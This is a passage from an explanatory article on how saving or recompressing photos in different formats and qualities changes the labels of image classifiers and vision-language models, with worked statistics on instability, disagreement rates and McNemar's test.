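The disagreement rate is the share of images for which two versions get different labels, whether or not either label is right. If the label for a photo of a purse changes from "safety pin" to "stethoscope", the disagreement rate goes up but instability doesn't. Cidon and colleagues leave such changes out of instability because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is more wrong.

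Researchers who retrain models call the disagreement rate churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines it as the expected disagreement between two models' predictions. The arithmetic is the same here, but the images change instead of the model.

### Lost and gained photos

Suppose each photo has two versions. Let l be the share of photos lost, meaning that the label goes from right to wrong, and g the share gained, from wrong to right. Let w be the share that go from one wrong label to a different wrong label. Then

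accuracy change = g − l

instability = g + l

disagreement rate = g + l + w

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper about replacing an old model with a new one, calls the lost images "negative flips" and the gained ones "positive flips."

Take an invented case with 1,000 photos. The classifier labels 540 of the originals correctly. Recompression loses 35 of these and gains 40 others.

| Original | Recompressed copy | Photos | Counts towards instability | Counts towards disagreement |
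| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 505 | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, same label | 390 | No | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, different label | 30 | No | Yes |

Accuracy rises from 54.0% to 54.5%, although 75 photos (7.5%) are unstable. The disagreement rate is 10.5% because it also counts the 30 photos in the table's last row, whose two versions get different wrong labels. In total, the classifier mislabels both versions of 420 photos. If we knew only the accuracy and instability, we couldn't tell how many of those 420 changed label, and the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 49.5%.

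Accuracy is an equally poor guide to instability. Instability is at least as large as the change in accuracy, so a half-point change means that at least 0.5% of photos are unstable. It is at most the sum of the two error rates, a limit it reaches when no photo is wrong in both versions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which can disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. For accuracies of 54.0% and 54.5%, instability can be anywhere from 0.5% to 91.5%.

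### More versions, more instability

Instability cannot fall as more versions of each photo are added. A photo classified correctly in one version and incorrectly in another remains unstable whatever label a third version gets, while a stable photo may become unstable. If the classifier mislabeled the third version of 10 of the 505 photos it had classified correctly in both versions, instability across the 1,000 photos would rise from 7.5% to at least 8.5%.

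An instability figure for four versions is therefore not comparable with one for three. One way to make them comparable is to average instability over all pairs of versions. With three versions, an unstable photo is right in one or two of them, so two of the three possible pairs contain a right and a wrong version. The average instability per pair is exactly two thirds of the overall figure. With four versions, there are six pairs. An unstable photo has three such mixed pairs if it is right in one or three versions, and four if it is right in two, so the average per pair is between a half and two thirds of the overall figure.

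### Testing a change in accuracy

The half-point gain in the invented case could easily be luck. A statistical test can check this, but it must account for the two accuracies coming from the same photos. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When LLMs get significantly worse* about language models, where researchers often compare two accuracies as if each came from its own set of questions. Doing that here would give the half-point difference a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 2.2 points. The correct figure is about 0.9, because most photos are scored the same both times and add nothing to the difference.

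McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the photos that changed between right and wrong. If recompression had no effect on accuracy, each of those photos would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin. With L photos lost and G gained, the test computes

(L − G)² / (L + G)

and compares the result with a known distribution (chi-squared with one degree of freedom). A value above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance. In the invented case the value is (35 − 40)² / 75, or 0.33, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 56% of the time. Among 75 changed photos, the split would have to be 46 to 29 before it passed the 5% level, which would be an accuracy change of 1.7 points.

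The test doesn't measure how unstable the predictions are. If recompression had corrected the predictions for 5 photos and made none wrong, accuracy would have risen by the same half point, and only 0.5% of photos would have been unstable. But the evidence for a real improvement would have been much stronger, because five changes all go in the same direction by chance only one time in 16. Kübler and colleagues show that, in general, a given change in accuracy is harder to detect when more answers change in both directions. A result can therefore be statistically insignificant even when many labels change.

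For three or more versions, an extension called Cochran's Q test checks whether all the accuracies could be equal.

### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon and colleagues released their experiment as a preprint in October 2020 and published it in 2021 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. The compression results are the same in both versions.

Cidon and colleagues gathered 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. Some came from Flickr and Amazon, and the team took others. A computer screen showed the pictures one after another in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. Five phones on a mount photographed the screen, and an app on each phone synchronized its shots with the display. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola. They photographed each picture five times, from five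 angles running left to right, according to the preprint. The phones took 68,125 photos in all.

The same fixed MobileNetV2 classified every photo. It could predict any ImageNet category, not just the five kinds of object on the screen. The team checked the predictions by hand. If a photo showed several objects, they counted only the one clearly in the foreground. For a bottle of red wine, they accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine", two overlapping ImageNet categories. Automatic scoring against a single label would have counted a switch between those two as a change from right to wrong, so checking by hand probably kept the instability figures lower.

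Accuracy on the photos as the phones saved them was similar for all five phones, between 59% and 64%, while instability across the phones was 14 to 17%. But phones differ in lens, sensor, image processing and file format. To isolate the effect of compression, Cidon and colleagues used raw photos, which hold the sensor's data before the phone turns it into a finished picture. Only the iPhone and the Samsung could save raw photos. The researchers then used ImageMagick, a free image converter, to make several files from each one.

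The strength of the design is that all versions of a photo come from a single exposure, so they share the same scene, focus and sensor noise. The same software converted them all, and the network is fixed, so only the way the file was saved can change a label.

### Three qualities, four formats and two converters

| Versions of each raw photo | Accuracy | Instability | Average instability per pair |
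| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG at quality 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF at default settings | 53.9%, 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.4% | 9.66% | 4.8% to 6.4% |
| PNG from ImageMagick and from Adobe Photoshop | 54.75%, 49.96% | 14.11% | 14.1% |

The 9.66% figure for formats and the 7.6% figure for quality settings are not directly comparable, because the first covers four versions and the second covers three. The last column, which follows from the arithmetic above, shows that the two results overlap per pair. This experiment therefore cannot establish whether switching format changes labels more often than switching JPEG quality does.

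Accuracy rose slightly as JPEG quality fell, which Cidon and colleagues found surprising, but the rise is too small to mean much. If about 5% of the photos changed between right and wrong from quality 100 to quality 50, a half-point difference would be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test only with about 7,700 independent photos. With the same share changing, the 1.3-point difference between JPEG and WebP would require about 1,140. The paper doesn't report the number of raw photos in these tests, and it can't be worked out from the totals because they don't match: 1,537 pictures, five phones and five angles make 38,425 photos, not the reported 68,125. The required numbers are also higher in practice because many of the photos show the same picture from another angle or on the other phone and so aren't independent.

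The paper's accuracies also seem to vary for other reasons. PNG files made by ImageMagick from raw photos scored 53.9% in the format test and 54.75% in the converter test, a gap larger than the whole spread among the three JPEG qualities. Cidon and colleagues don't explain this gap, which may come from a different selection of photos or different conversion settings.

In one published example, the classifier labelled the HEIF version of a photo "backpack" and the JPEG and PNG versions "bonnet". It labelled another photo "purse" as a JPEG, "safety pin" as HEIF and "stethoscope" as a PNG. It labelled a third "beer bottle" at JPEG quality 100 and "lighter" at 85 and 50. Since unstable photos have at least one correct label and only five kinds of object were on the screen, the first photo must show a backpack and the second a purse. In both, the lossless PNG got the wrong label and a lossy file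 got the right one. Compression removes information, but when a photo is near the border between two categories, the resulting change in the scores can as easily correct the label as make it wrong.

The third row of the table comes from a different test. A phone's image signal processor turns raw sensor data into a picture through steps such as filling in missing colours, correcting for the lens and reducing noise. Cidon and colleagues couldn't access the phones' own processors, so they used ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop as stand-ins. Both programs saved the pictures as PNG files, so lossy compression did not affect the results.

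With only two versions, the losses and gains can be calculated from the accuracies and the instability. Going from Photoshop's files to ImageMagick's, the classifier became correct on 9.45% of photos and incorrect on 4.66%, which gives an instability of 14.11%. That is two to three times the instability of an average pair in the compression tests, and the losses and gains were much less balanced. However, converters can give a photo noticeably different colours and contrast, and there is no claim in the paper that the two conversions looked alike. The 14.11% is therefore a useful measure of how much the choice of raw converter matters, but not of how much predictions change when pictures look identical.

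A Samsung phone took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart, controlled by software so that nobody touched the phone. The photos look the same to the naked eye, yet MobileNetV2 labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Both had the same format and quality, so random noise from the sensor, strongest along the edges of objects, was enough to change the prediction.

The experiment doesn't show how the instability from recompressing one photo compares with the instability from retaking it. Cidon and colleagues found that predictions were much more stable across repeat photos from one phone than across photos from different phones, but the repeats were taken from different angles, so both sensor noise and viewpoint varied. A direct comparison would need many pairs of photos taken from the same position and all saved in the same way.

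Studies that compress models instead of images have begun to include a baseline of this kind. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which examines how small a decision-making model can get before its decisions change, reports reruns of the uncompressed model with its questions in different orders and batches. The answers that change between runs are the noise floor. The equivalent for the photo compression tests is to run the same file through the same network twice. That should give a floor of practically zero, since the phones in the separate hardware test agreed on every PNG. The 7.6% and 9.66% are therefore real effects of the files.

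### From this experiment to "format matters"

The experiment shows that saving a photo differently can change the classifier's label even when the images look identical, and that accuracy doesn't measure how often this happens. The broader conclusion that the choice between JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF matters in itself has several problems.

One possible explanation is that the default settings were unequal. ImageMagick's *command line options* page gives the default JPEG quality as 92 when the program can't estimate a quality from the input, as with a raw photo. At 90 or above, it keeps the full colour resolution. The default for lossy WebP is quality 75, according to ImageMagick's *WebP Encoding Options*. These defaults may have been different in 2020, but the average JPEG in the format test was larger than the quality 85 files and smaller than the quality 100 files, which fits a setting of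 92. So the test probably compared a lightly compressed JPEG in full colour with a more heavily compressed WebP, which always uses 4:2:0 subsampling. Changing JPEG quality alone produces about as much instability per pair as changing the format, so the unequal settings could account for much or all of the format result.

It is also unclear exactly what changed between the files in the quality test. Cidon and colleagues describe their compression parameter as one that Google suggests for machine learning, but the page they cite, Google's *Optimize Images*, is about making web pages load faster. It recommends lowering JPEG quality to 85 and reducing colour resolution to 4:2:0. If the team used 4:2:0 for every file, the three versions differ only in quantisation. If they set only the quality number, ImageMagick may have kept full colour resolution at quality 100 and reduced it at 85 and 50.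 They don't specify which they did. The difference matters for working out which step in JPEG compression changes the labels, but not for someone who only moves a quality slider.

The network, MobileNetV2, dates from 2018, was small even then, and got barely more than half of these photos right. Low accuracy leaves a lot of room for instability. If it scores 54% on each of two versions of the photos, up to 92% of photos can be unstable, but if it scores 95% on each, the limit is 10%, reached only when no photo is misclassified in both versions. The percentages from this experiment should therefore not be applied to current models, though those models could still change individual labels while their accuracy stays level.

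The five classes are a small and unusual sample of ImageNet's 1,000. Three of them are bottles, which are easy to mistake for one another. In the comparison across phones, instability varied widely between classes, and this variation didn't show up in per-class accuracy. A different five classes might have given a result well above or below 7.6%.

The photos are also photos of a screen. Screens have their own pixel grid and limited brightness, and many of the pictures on this one had probably been through a lossy encoder before they reached Flickr or Amazon. The raw file is a faithful starting point for recompression, but it records a picture of a backpack on a screen, not a real backpack in a room. Re-photographing pictures can produce results that depend on the setup. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt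 to rebuild a setup of this kind, based on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a set of re-photographed ImageNet pictures. A method called Lens had an advantage over the camera's automatic exposure in the original pictures, but not in the rebuilt setup. The paper lists differences in cameras, light metering and JPEG processing among the possible reasons. That finding concerns exposure, not compression, so it doesn't contradict Cidon and colleagues, but it is a reason to repeat their test on photos of real objects.

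All of these problems leave the true size of the effect uncertain in both directions, but leaving out changes from one wrong label to another can only make the count of changed labels too low. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also left out changes between wrong answers when they compared language models before and after compressing the models' weights. Including those changes raised the number of changed answers on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%. Those tests offer only a few options per question, while a wrong ImageNet label can change to 998 other wrong labels and only one right one. MobileNetV2 was also wrong on nearly half of the photos, so the missing part could well be larger here. As measures of how often any label changed, right or wrong, 7.6% and 9.66% are therefore lower limits for these photos and this network.

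### Whether it matters if accuracy holds steady

One could accept these numbers and still argue that the instability is harmless. When a photo's top two labels are almost tied, the classifier's choice between them is close to a guess, so a right answer on the JPEG was partly luck. Recompressing the photo can change that choice, as could taking the photo a second later. About as many people gain a right answer as lose one, so the average user, who only ever sees one version of a photo, is no worse off. On this view, instability measures how many photos are hard for the classifier, which was already clear from its 54% accuracy.

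The best evidence for this view comes from language models. Kübler and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B some 25,000 test questions, then repeated the test with changes that in theory make no difference, such as using other hardware or just running it again. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic caused between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers to change between right and wrong. They also tried versions of the model that used less precise numbers. In one version, 8.71% of answers changed between right and wrong, with no loss of accuracy. In another, which stored its working memory in 8-bit numbers, 9.03% changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far too much to be due to chance. The two versions changed nearly the same share of answers, but only in the second did newly wrong answers clearly outnumber newly right ones. Kübler and colleagues conclude that testing accuracy properly is better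 than counting changed answers, because there is no principled way to decide how much change is normal.

Dutta and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar data. In their tests, compressing a model usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but up to 13.6% of its answers switched from right to wrong or wrong to right. When they tested the compressed models in written conversations, those with many changed answers did significantly worse, a problem that could not be seen in their multiple-choice accuracy. They concede that accuracy alone might be enough if the model's real task closely matches the test.

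That concession applies to much of photo classification. Recompressing a file doesn't change the classifier, so it can't cause hidden damage to the model that might surface in another task. If the task is to label photos and the test photos resemble the real ones, steady test accuracy means that accuracy should also hold in use. The remaining dispute is whether recompressed files only need to match the originals in average accuracy or must each get the same prediction.

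Average accuracy is enough for a researcher choosing a format for a test set, or for a company that labels millions of photos once and wants as few errors as possible. It is also enough for estimating how common backpacks are in a large collection, provided that losses and gains balance within each category. Overall accuracy can stay level even if the classifier finds more purses and fewer backpacks. McNemar's test can check the balance in each category.

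A system needs the same label for every version of an image if it compares labels across versions or acts on a changed label. Suppose an online shop converts its archive of product photos from JPEG to WebP and reclassifies them. If 5% of the labels change, thousands of products move to other categories. Some may move to the right one, but that doesn't help the owner of a backpack now listed under bonnets. Engineers investigating a complaint may find that their copy of a photo gets a different label from the user's. The problem is worse for a filter that blocks banned pictures, because an uploader whose photo is rejected can save it in another format and try again.

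In the format test, mean accuracy over the four formats was about 54.4%, but a user who could try every format until one worked would have got a right label for between 57% and 62% of photos. A service that has to recognise the object however the user saves the file would have succeeded on between 47% and 52%, the share labelled correctly in all four formats. These ranges follow from the accuracies and the instability, and they can't be narrowed without knowing how many versions of each unstable photo were labelled correctly, which Cidon and colleagues didn't publish.

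## Results on other classifiers and on vision-language models

The phone-photo experiment tested only one small network on five kinds of object. Other researchers have run larger classifiers on compressed ImageNet photos, though mostly to measure lost accuracy, and often at settings where anyone can see the damage. Many ImageNet photos are close in size to the 640 by 480 photos in KonJND-1k, where a typical viewer noticed JPEG compression only at quality 79 or below. ImageNet photos compressed at quality 80 or 90 therefore look identical to the originals to most people. At quality 10 the damage is visible, and at quality 50 its visibility depends on the photo.

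### Nine classifiers scored against their own answers

Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024) tested nine ImageNet classifiers from three families in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*. ResNets (2015) build their predictions from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, or ViTs (2020), cut the picture into squares and relate every square to every other. Swin transformers (2021) do the same within smaller windows. The team used published versions of all nine and did not retrain them for compressed images.

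They scored each classifier in two ways. The absolute score is ordinary accuracy, measured against the true labels. For the relative score, they treated the classifier's own label for the uncompressed photo as the right answer and counted how often the compressed photo got the same label. This gives

relative top-1 accuracy = 1 − disagreement rate

so a relative score of 95% means that 5% of the labels changed. The method needs no true labels, so anyone can apply it to their own photos. Reich and colleagues also computed a relative top-5 score, which checks whether the original label is still among the classifier's five highest. A label that slips from first to second place counts against the top-1 score but not the top-5 score. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how many of the changed labels stayed near the top.

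The accuracy of all nine classifiers fell only slightly as quality dropped to about 30, but steeply below quality 20. At the strongest compression, the largest Swin model's accuracy fell from about 83% to below 20%. For settings where most people see no change, the paper gives exact losses for one network, labeled ResNet-50. This network started at 79.0% accuracy and lost 1.9% at quality 90 and 3.1% at quality 80.

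The disagreement rate must be at least as large as the loss of accuracy. If the 3.1% loss at quality 80 is in percentage points, at least 3.1% of the labels changed. If it is relative to the original 79.0% accuracy, the loss is 2.4 points, so at least 2.4% of the labels changed. At quality 90, the corresponding minimums are 1.9% and 1.5%. The true rates are probably higher, since these minimums count only net losses.

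The two sets of curves have similar shapes, which Reich and colleagues take as support for the relative score. The similarity is most convincing under heavy compression, where losses far outnumber gains. At high quality the two scores can differ, because the relative score can only fall from 100%, while accuracy can stay level or rise.

### Compressing before or after the photo shrinks

A loss of two or three points at such high quality is surprising next to the results of Ehrlich and colleagues, who also used ImageNet. Their nine classifiers, with designs from 2014 to 2019, had these top-1 accuracies (in %):

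| Classifier | Uncompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 73.44 | 73.46 | 73.24 | 71.99 | 59.27 |
| InceptionV3 | 77.33 | 77.30 | 77.14 | 76.38 | 69.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.84 | 68.92 | 68.84 | 68.08 | 57.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.31 | 75.34 | 75.09 | 74.43 | 63.43 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.91 | 76.96 | 76.79 | 75.83 | 66.12 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.99 | 77.06 | 76.88 | 76.07 | 66.96 |
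| ResNeXt-101 | 78.81 | 78.75 | 78.56 | 77.60 | 68.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.72 | 70.86 | 70.60 | 69.47 | 57.23 |
| EfficientNet B3 | 83.98 | 83.75 | 83.37 | 82.67 | 77.24 |

At quality 90, six classifiers scored slightly higher than on the uncompressed photos and three slightly lower. If 3% of the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's standard test changed between right and wrong, a difference would need to exceed about 0.15 points to be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test. Only EfficientNet B3's loss of 0.23 points exceeds that. At quality 80, the largest loss was 0.61 points, again for EfficientNet B3, which was the most accurate of the nine. Ehrlich and colleagues measured accuracy but not disagreement, so many labels could have changed even though accuracy barely did, as happened with the phone photos.

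MobileNetV2 lost 1.25 points between the uncompressed photos and quality 50, so this test provides no evidence that its small gain on recompressed phone photos was a real benefit of compression.

At quality 80, Reich and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost more than ten times as much accuracy as Ehrlich and colleagues' ResNet-50. Reich and colleagues may have tested ResNet-101 instead, because their paper's list of models pairs the name ResNet-50 with the software identifier for ResNet-101. That can't explain the gap, since Ehrlich and colleagues' ResNet-101 lost only 0.12 points. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, as the two teams took their trained networks from different software libraries.

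Another likely reason is the order of the steps. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed the whole photo, then shrank and cropped it. Reich and colleagues shrank the photo until its shorter side was 256 pixels, cut out the central 224 by 224, and only then compressed it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters, taking 500 by 375 pixels as a typical size for an ImageNet photo:

| What JPEG compresses | JPEG blocks in the area the classifier sees | Pixels averaged into each input pixel | Rough reduction in the typical error |
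| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finished 224 by 224 crop | 784 | 1 | None |
| An ImageNet photo of 500 by 375 pixels | About 1,700 | About 2 | 1.5 times |
| A phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels | About 109,000 | About 140 | 12 times |

The last column assumes that errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, so averaging n of them divides the typical error by √n. JPEG errors aren't independent within a block, so the factors are only a guide, but the ranking should hold. Compressing the finished crop is therefore a much harsher test than compressing a phone photo at the same quality number. Ehrlich and colleagues' test applies the steps in a realistic order, but it is also harsher than compressing a phone photo because ImageNet photos are small to begin with. A model that takes larger pictures shrinks each photo less, so more of the compression error remains.

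ImageNet's photos are already JPEGs, which affects the two tests differently. Ehrlich and colleagues resaved whole photos, so the new blocks lined up with the old ones, and the coefficients that the first save had set to zero stayed close to zero. The second save therefore did less damage than a first save would do to an uncompressed photo. Reich and colleagues shrank and cropped the photos before resaving them, which moved the picture off the old block grid, so the second save introduced new errors throughout.

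For a raw phone photo, the small losses that Ehrlich and colleagues found are therefore too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. Shrinking doesn't remove the problem, since labels still changed in the phone-photo results. Neither team ran one network on the same photos in both orders, which is necessary to measure the effect of the order alone.

JPEG compression after shrinking doesn't always change average results noticeably. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested how well people and three early networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) recognise degraded pictures. They cropped and shrank ImageNet photos to 256 by 256 pixels, then removed the colour, lowered the contrast, added noise or distorted the shapes, and saved the results as JPEG. To check that JPEG wasn't affecting the comparison, they repeated all the network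 tests with PNG files, and only the contrast experiment gave noticeably different results.

Geirhos and colleagues explain that JPEG can slightly alter the contrast of a low-contrast picture. Such pictures are vulnerable because JPEG's quantisation steps stay the same size however faint the picture is. At 1% contrast, the lowest setting Geirhos and colleagues used, the entire picture fits between brightness levels 126 and 129, so the coefficient for the finest pattern in a block can be no larger than about 10. At quality 75, a common default, the quantisation step for that coefficient is 50. The coefficient therefore always rounds to zero, and JPEG loses detail that PNG would keep.

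At ordinary contrast, the check supports the idea that average accuracy barely depends on whether images are saved as JPEG or PNG, but it is a weak test of whether individual labels change. The networks chose among only 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and bottle, so a switch from one breed of dog to another didn't count as a change.

### Tasks that depend on finer detail

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it, and segmentation, in which it labels every pixel. The usual score for detection is mean average precision, which rewards finding the right objects in the right places. For segmentation it is mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. The scales differ, so the losses are easier to compare as a share of each network's uncompressed score:

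| Task and network | Loss at quality 90 | Loss at quality 80 | Loss at quality 50 | Loss at quality 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, ResNet-50 | None | 0.3% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Detection, Faster R-CNN | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 42% |
| Segmentation, HRNetV2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 39% |

Visible damage therefore hurts the more detailed tasks far more than classification, but at quality 80 and above all three losses are small. At quality 10, about half of the detection errors were objects that the network missed. At higher qualities, badly placed boxes made up a larger share of the errors.

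Reich and colleagues report worse results for segmentation. Their networks' results changed little above quality 90 but got steadily worse below it. In one street scene at quality 60, a network relabelled parts of a pavement and a pole as fence. At quality 20, it mislabelled large parts of the scene, including the road, although Reich and colleagues judged the picture to look much like the original. Part of the difference from Ehrlich and colleagues' results comes from the scoring. Reich and colleagues compared each network's output with its own output on the uncompressed picture, so every changed pixel counted as an error, even where the change corrected a mistake.

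High-quality JPEG compression can also reduce a classifier's accuracy to nearly chance. Ehrlich and colleagues tested two networks that decide whether a picture is a real photo or the product of an image generator. At quality 90, one fell from 99.96% accuracy to 99.84%. The other, which judges a picture patch by patch, fell from 93.83% of patches correct to 53.26%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both had some lightly compressed JPEGs in their training data. The second network seems to have relied on pixel patterns that people can't see and JPEG removes. So the steady accuracy of ImageNet classifiers at quality 90 doesn't guarantee that networks trained for other tasks will be as stable.

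Scientific images raise the same concern, because researchers use a model's output as a measurement. In *Statistical distortion of supervised learning predictions in optical microscopy*, Pomarico, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) studied how compressing microscope images distorts the predictions of models trained on labelled examples.

### Vision-language models at settings people barely notice

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. It can name an object as a classifier does, but most tests ask more specific questions. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked nine such models the same questions about images saved at JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90 and at a default setting. Four models were commercial (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o), and anyone can download the other five. Feng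 and colleagues regard compression above quality 70 as largely imperceptible, and the human tests support this for most photos.

In the relative-depth test from the BLINK benchmark, each picture has two marked points, and the model must say which is closer to the camera. The MME benchmark asks more conventional questions, such as whether an object is present or which landmark a photo shows. The models' ranking shifted considerably between JPEG settings on the depth test, but only one pair of models swapped places on MME.

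The size of the depth test makes the shifting ranks hard to interpret. BLINK has roughly 100 questions of each kind, and the scores that Feng and colleagues print for the depth test fit a total of 85. Converted into correct answers, their standard ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Model | Correct answers out of 85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Llama 4 Scout | 76 |
| 2 (tied) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 |
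| 4 (tied) | InternVL3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 65 |
| 6 | GPT-4.1 | 64 |
| 7 | GPT-4o | 61 |
| 8 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60 |
| 9 | Gemma 3-4B | 45 |

GPT-4.1 placed sixth, only two correct answers behind second place. With 85 questions and a score near 77%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, or nearly eight answers, which is more than the gap between second place and eighth. A different set of questions could easily have produced a different order.

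Feng and colleagues demonstrate this themselves. They built a larger collection of the same kinds of question, drew 1,000 random sets of 100 from it, and found that the models' ranking changed from set to set with no change in compression. Scores on MME varied less, even with sets of the same size. They point out that models typically score 30 to 60% on tests like BLINK but 80 to 90% on more mature ones, and that chance variation is larger for scores near 50%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that scores 50% and 3 points for one that scores 90%.

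However, random choice of questions can't explain the JPEG result by itself. The questions were the same at all four settings, so a rank could change only if some answers changed. The ranks don't show how many answers changed or whether compression was the cause. A vision-language model can answer differently when it gets the same file twice. In the language-model tests by Kübler and colleagues, rerunning a model or moving it to other hardware switched 1.3 to 2.8% of answers between right and wrong. On an 85-question test, that would be one or two answers, enough to rearrange the middle of this ranking. Repeated runs on identical files would show how much of the change in ranks is due to JPEG.

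Feng and colleagues suggest that compression matters more on the depth test because the task depends on finer image detail. This is plausible and fits with object detection's greater sensitivity to compression. But the test is small and the models' scores are close, so their ranks would move more even if JPEG changed the same share of answers on both benchmarks. The markers could also be a cause, because the standard marker is a small red circle, and small, strongly coloured shapes lose sharpness when an encoder halves the colour resolution.

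Feng and colleagues measured the effects of visible changes to the markers more firmly. Replacing the circle with a square, for example, cut InternVL3-8B's score on the depth test from 65 correct answers to 54. They report the JPEG experiment only as ranks, so it doesn't provide an instability or disagreement rate, but it is still a good reason to keep JPEG quality fixed when comparing models. Newer versions have replaced the four commercial models, so the result may not hold for the models people use now.

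### Vision-language models on visibly damaged pictures

There is more evidence on heavy compression. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on more than a million compressed pictures. They used 11 codecs, but JPEG only at qualities 1, 3, 5 and 6. At quality 5, the permitted values for a block's average brightness are 20 levels apart, so smooth areas break up into obvious squares. The results don't cover pictures that look identical, but they show whether better models handle compression better and whether the choice of codec matters.

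Models that scored higher on clean images mostly scored higher on compressed ones too, but their scores didn't necessarily drop less. Zhang and colleagues compared InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters and found that the larger models didn't consistently lose fewer points.

Better training doesn't necessarily reduce the loss either. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, present a training method meant to make a model look back at the picture while it reasons. They compared it with two existing methods, GRPO and VPPO, on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's answers fit what the picture shows. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the scores are percentages:

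| Training method | Uncompressed | JPEG quality 10 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62.8 | 53.9 | 8.9 |
| VPPO | 64.2 | 54.6 | 9.6 |
| RECAP | 66.6 | 57.0 | 9.6 |

RECAP has the highest score in both columns, but its lead over GRPO shrinks from 3.8 to 3.1 points under compression. Kang and colleagues also tested quality 70, which they call near-imperceptible, but they give exact figures only for quality 10, where the blocks are clearly visible.

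Heavy compression lowers scores partly because it removes information and partly because the model isn't used to such pictures. Zhang and colleagues estimated the two effects by training a Qwen2.5-VL model further on compressed pictures. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, JPEG cut the score from 86.2 to 49.9, and the extra training brought it back to 79.4, so most of the information needed was still in the files. On SEEDBench, a broader set of multiple-choice questions, JPEG cut the score from 73.8 to 60.6, and training brought it back only to 64.3. Better training might recover more, so the points regained are a minimum estimate of the loss due to unfamiliarity.

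The codecs differed greatly, and their ranking depended on the task. For each codec, the next table gives the average number of points Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost across the file sizes tested. RDEIC and StableCodec are generative codecs, which use a neural network to fill in plausible detail when they decode a very small file.

| Codec | Loss on SEEDBench (out of 100) | Loss on OCRBench, a test of reading text (out of 1,000) |
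| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 18.0 | 335 |
| HEVC | 8.9 | 232 |
| RDEIC | 2.2 | 400 |
| StableCodec | 4.5 | 662 |

The generative codecs did best on questions about scenes and worst on reading text. They invent detail, which can look convincing in a tree but usually produces the wrong letter in text. HEVC beat JPEG on both tests, although the comparison isn't exact because the range of file sizes differed between codecs.

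HEVC's lead was measured at tiny file sizes, where JPEG pictures look much worse than HEVC ones, so a model's lower score on JPEGs may reflect the greater damage. The lead therefore doesn't show that HEIF photos give more stable labels than JPEGs at everyday settings. Like Cidon and colleagues' format test, this comparison didn't match the codecs for visual quality. It's also unclear which computed quality measure to match them by, because Zhang and colleagues found that PSNR tracked the models' scores best on reading text, while measures designed to capture texture or overall realism did better on most of the broader tests.

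## Why an invisible change can alter a label

A label can change after recompression for two main reasons. The classifier's top two scores may have been almost equal, so nearly any small change could have reversed them. Or the network may have learned in training to treat signs of compression as clues to what a photo shows. Both explanations can apply to the same photo, but they predict different things about which labels change.

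### A small margin

The argument from near ties has four premises:

1. A classifier prints the label with the highest score, however small its lead.
2. Saving a photo differently changes the pixels slightly, which changes the scores slightly.
3. The label changes only if another class makes up the whole lead.
4. Many photos have such a small lead that an invisible change can reverse it.

Most of this follows from how a classifier works. Only the claim that many photos have a small lead needs evidence.

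A network's raw scores can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the gap between the raw scores of classes a and b is

z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

If a network gives "purse" a probability of 0.36 and "backpack" 0.34, their scores before the softmax differ by about 0.06. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the scores differ by about 2.9, so they have to move about 50 times as far before the label changes.

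How far recompression moves the gap depends on which pixels change. Let m be the margin, here the gap between the two highest raw scores. For a small change,

new gap ≈ m + ∇g · δ

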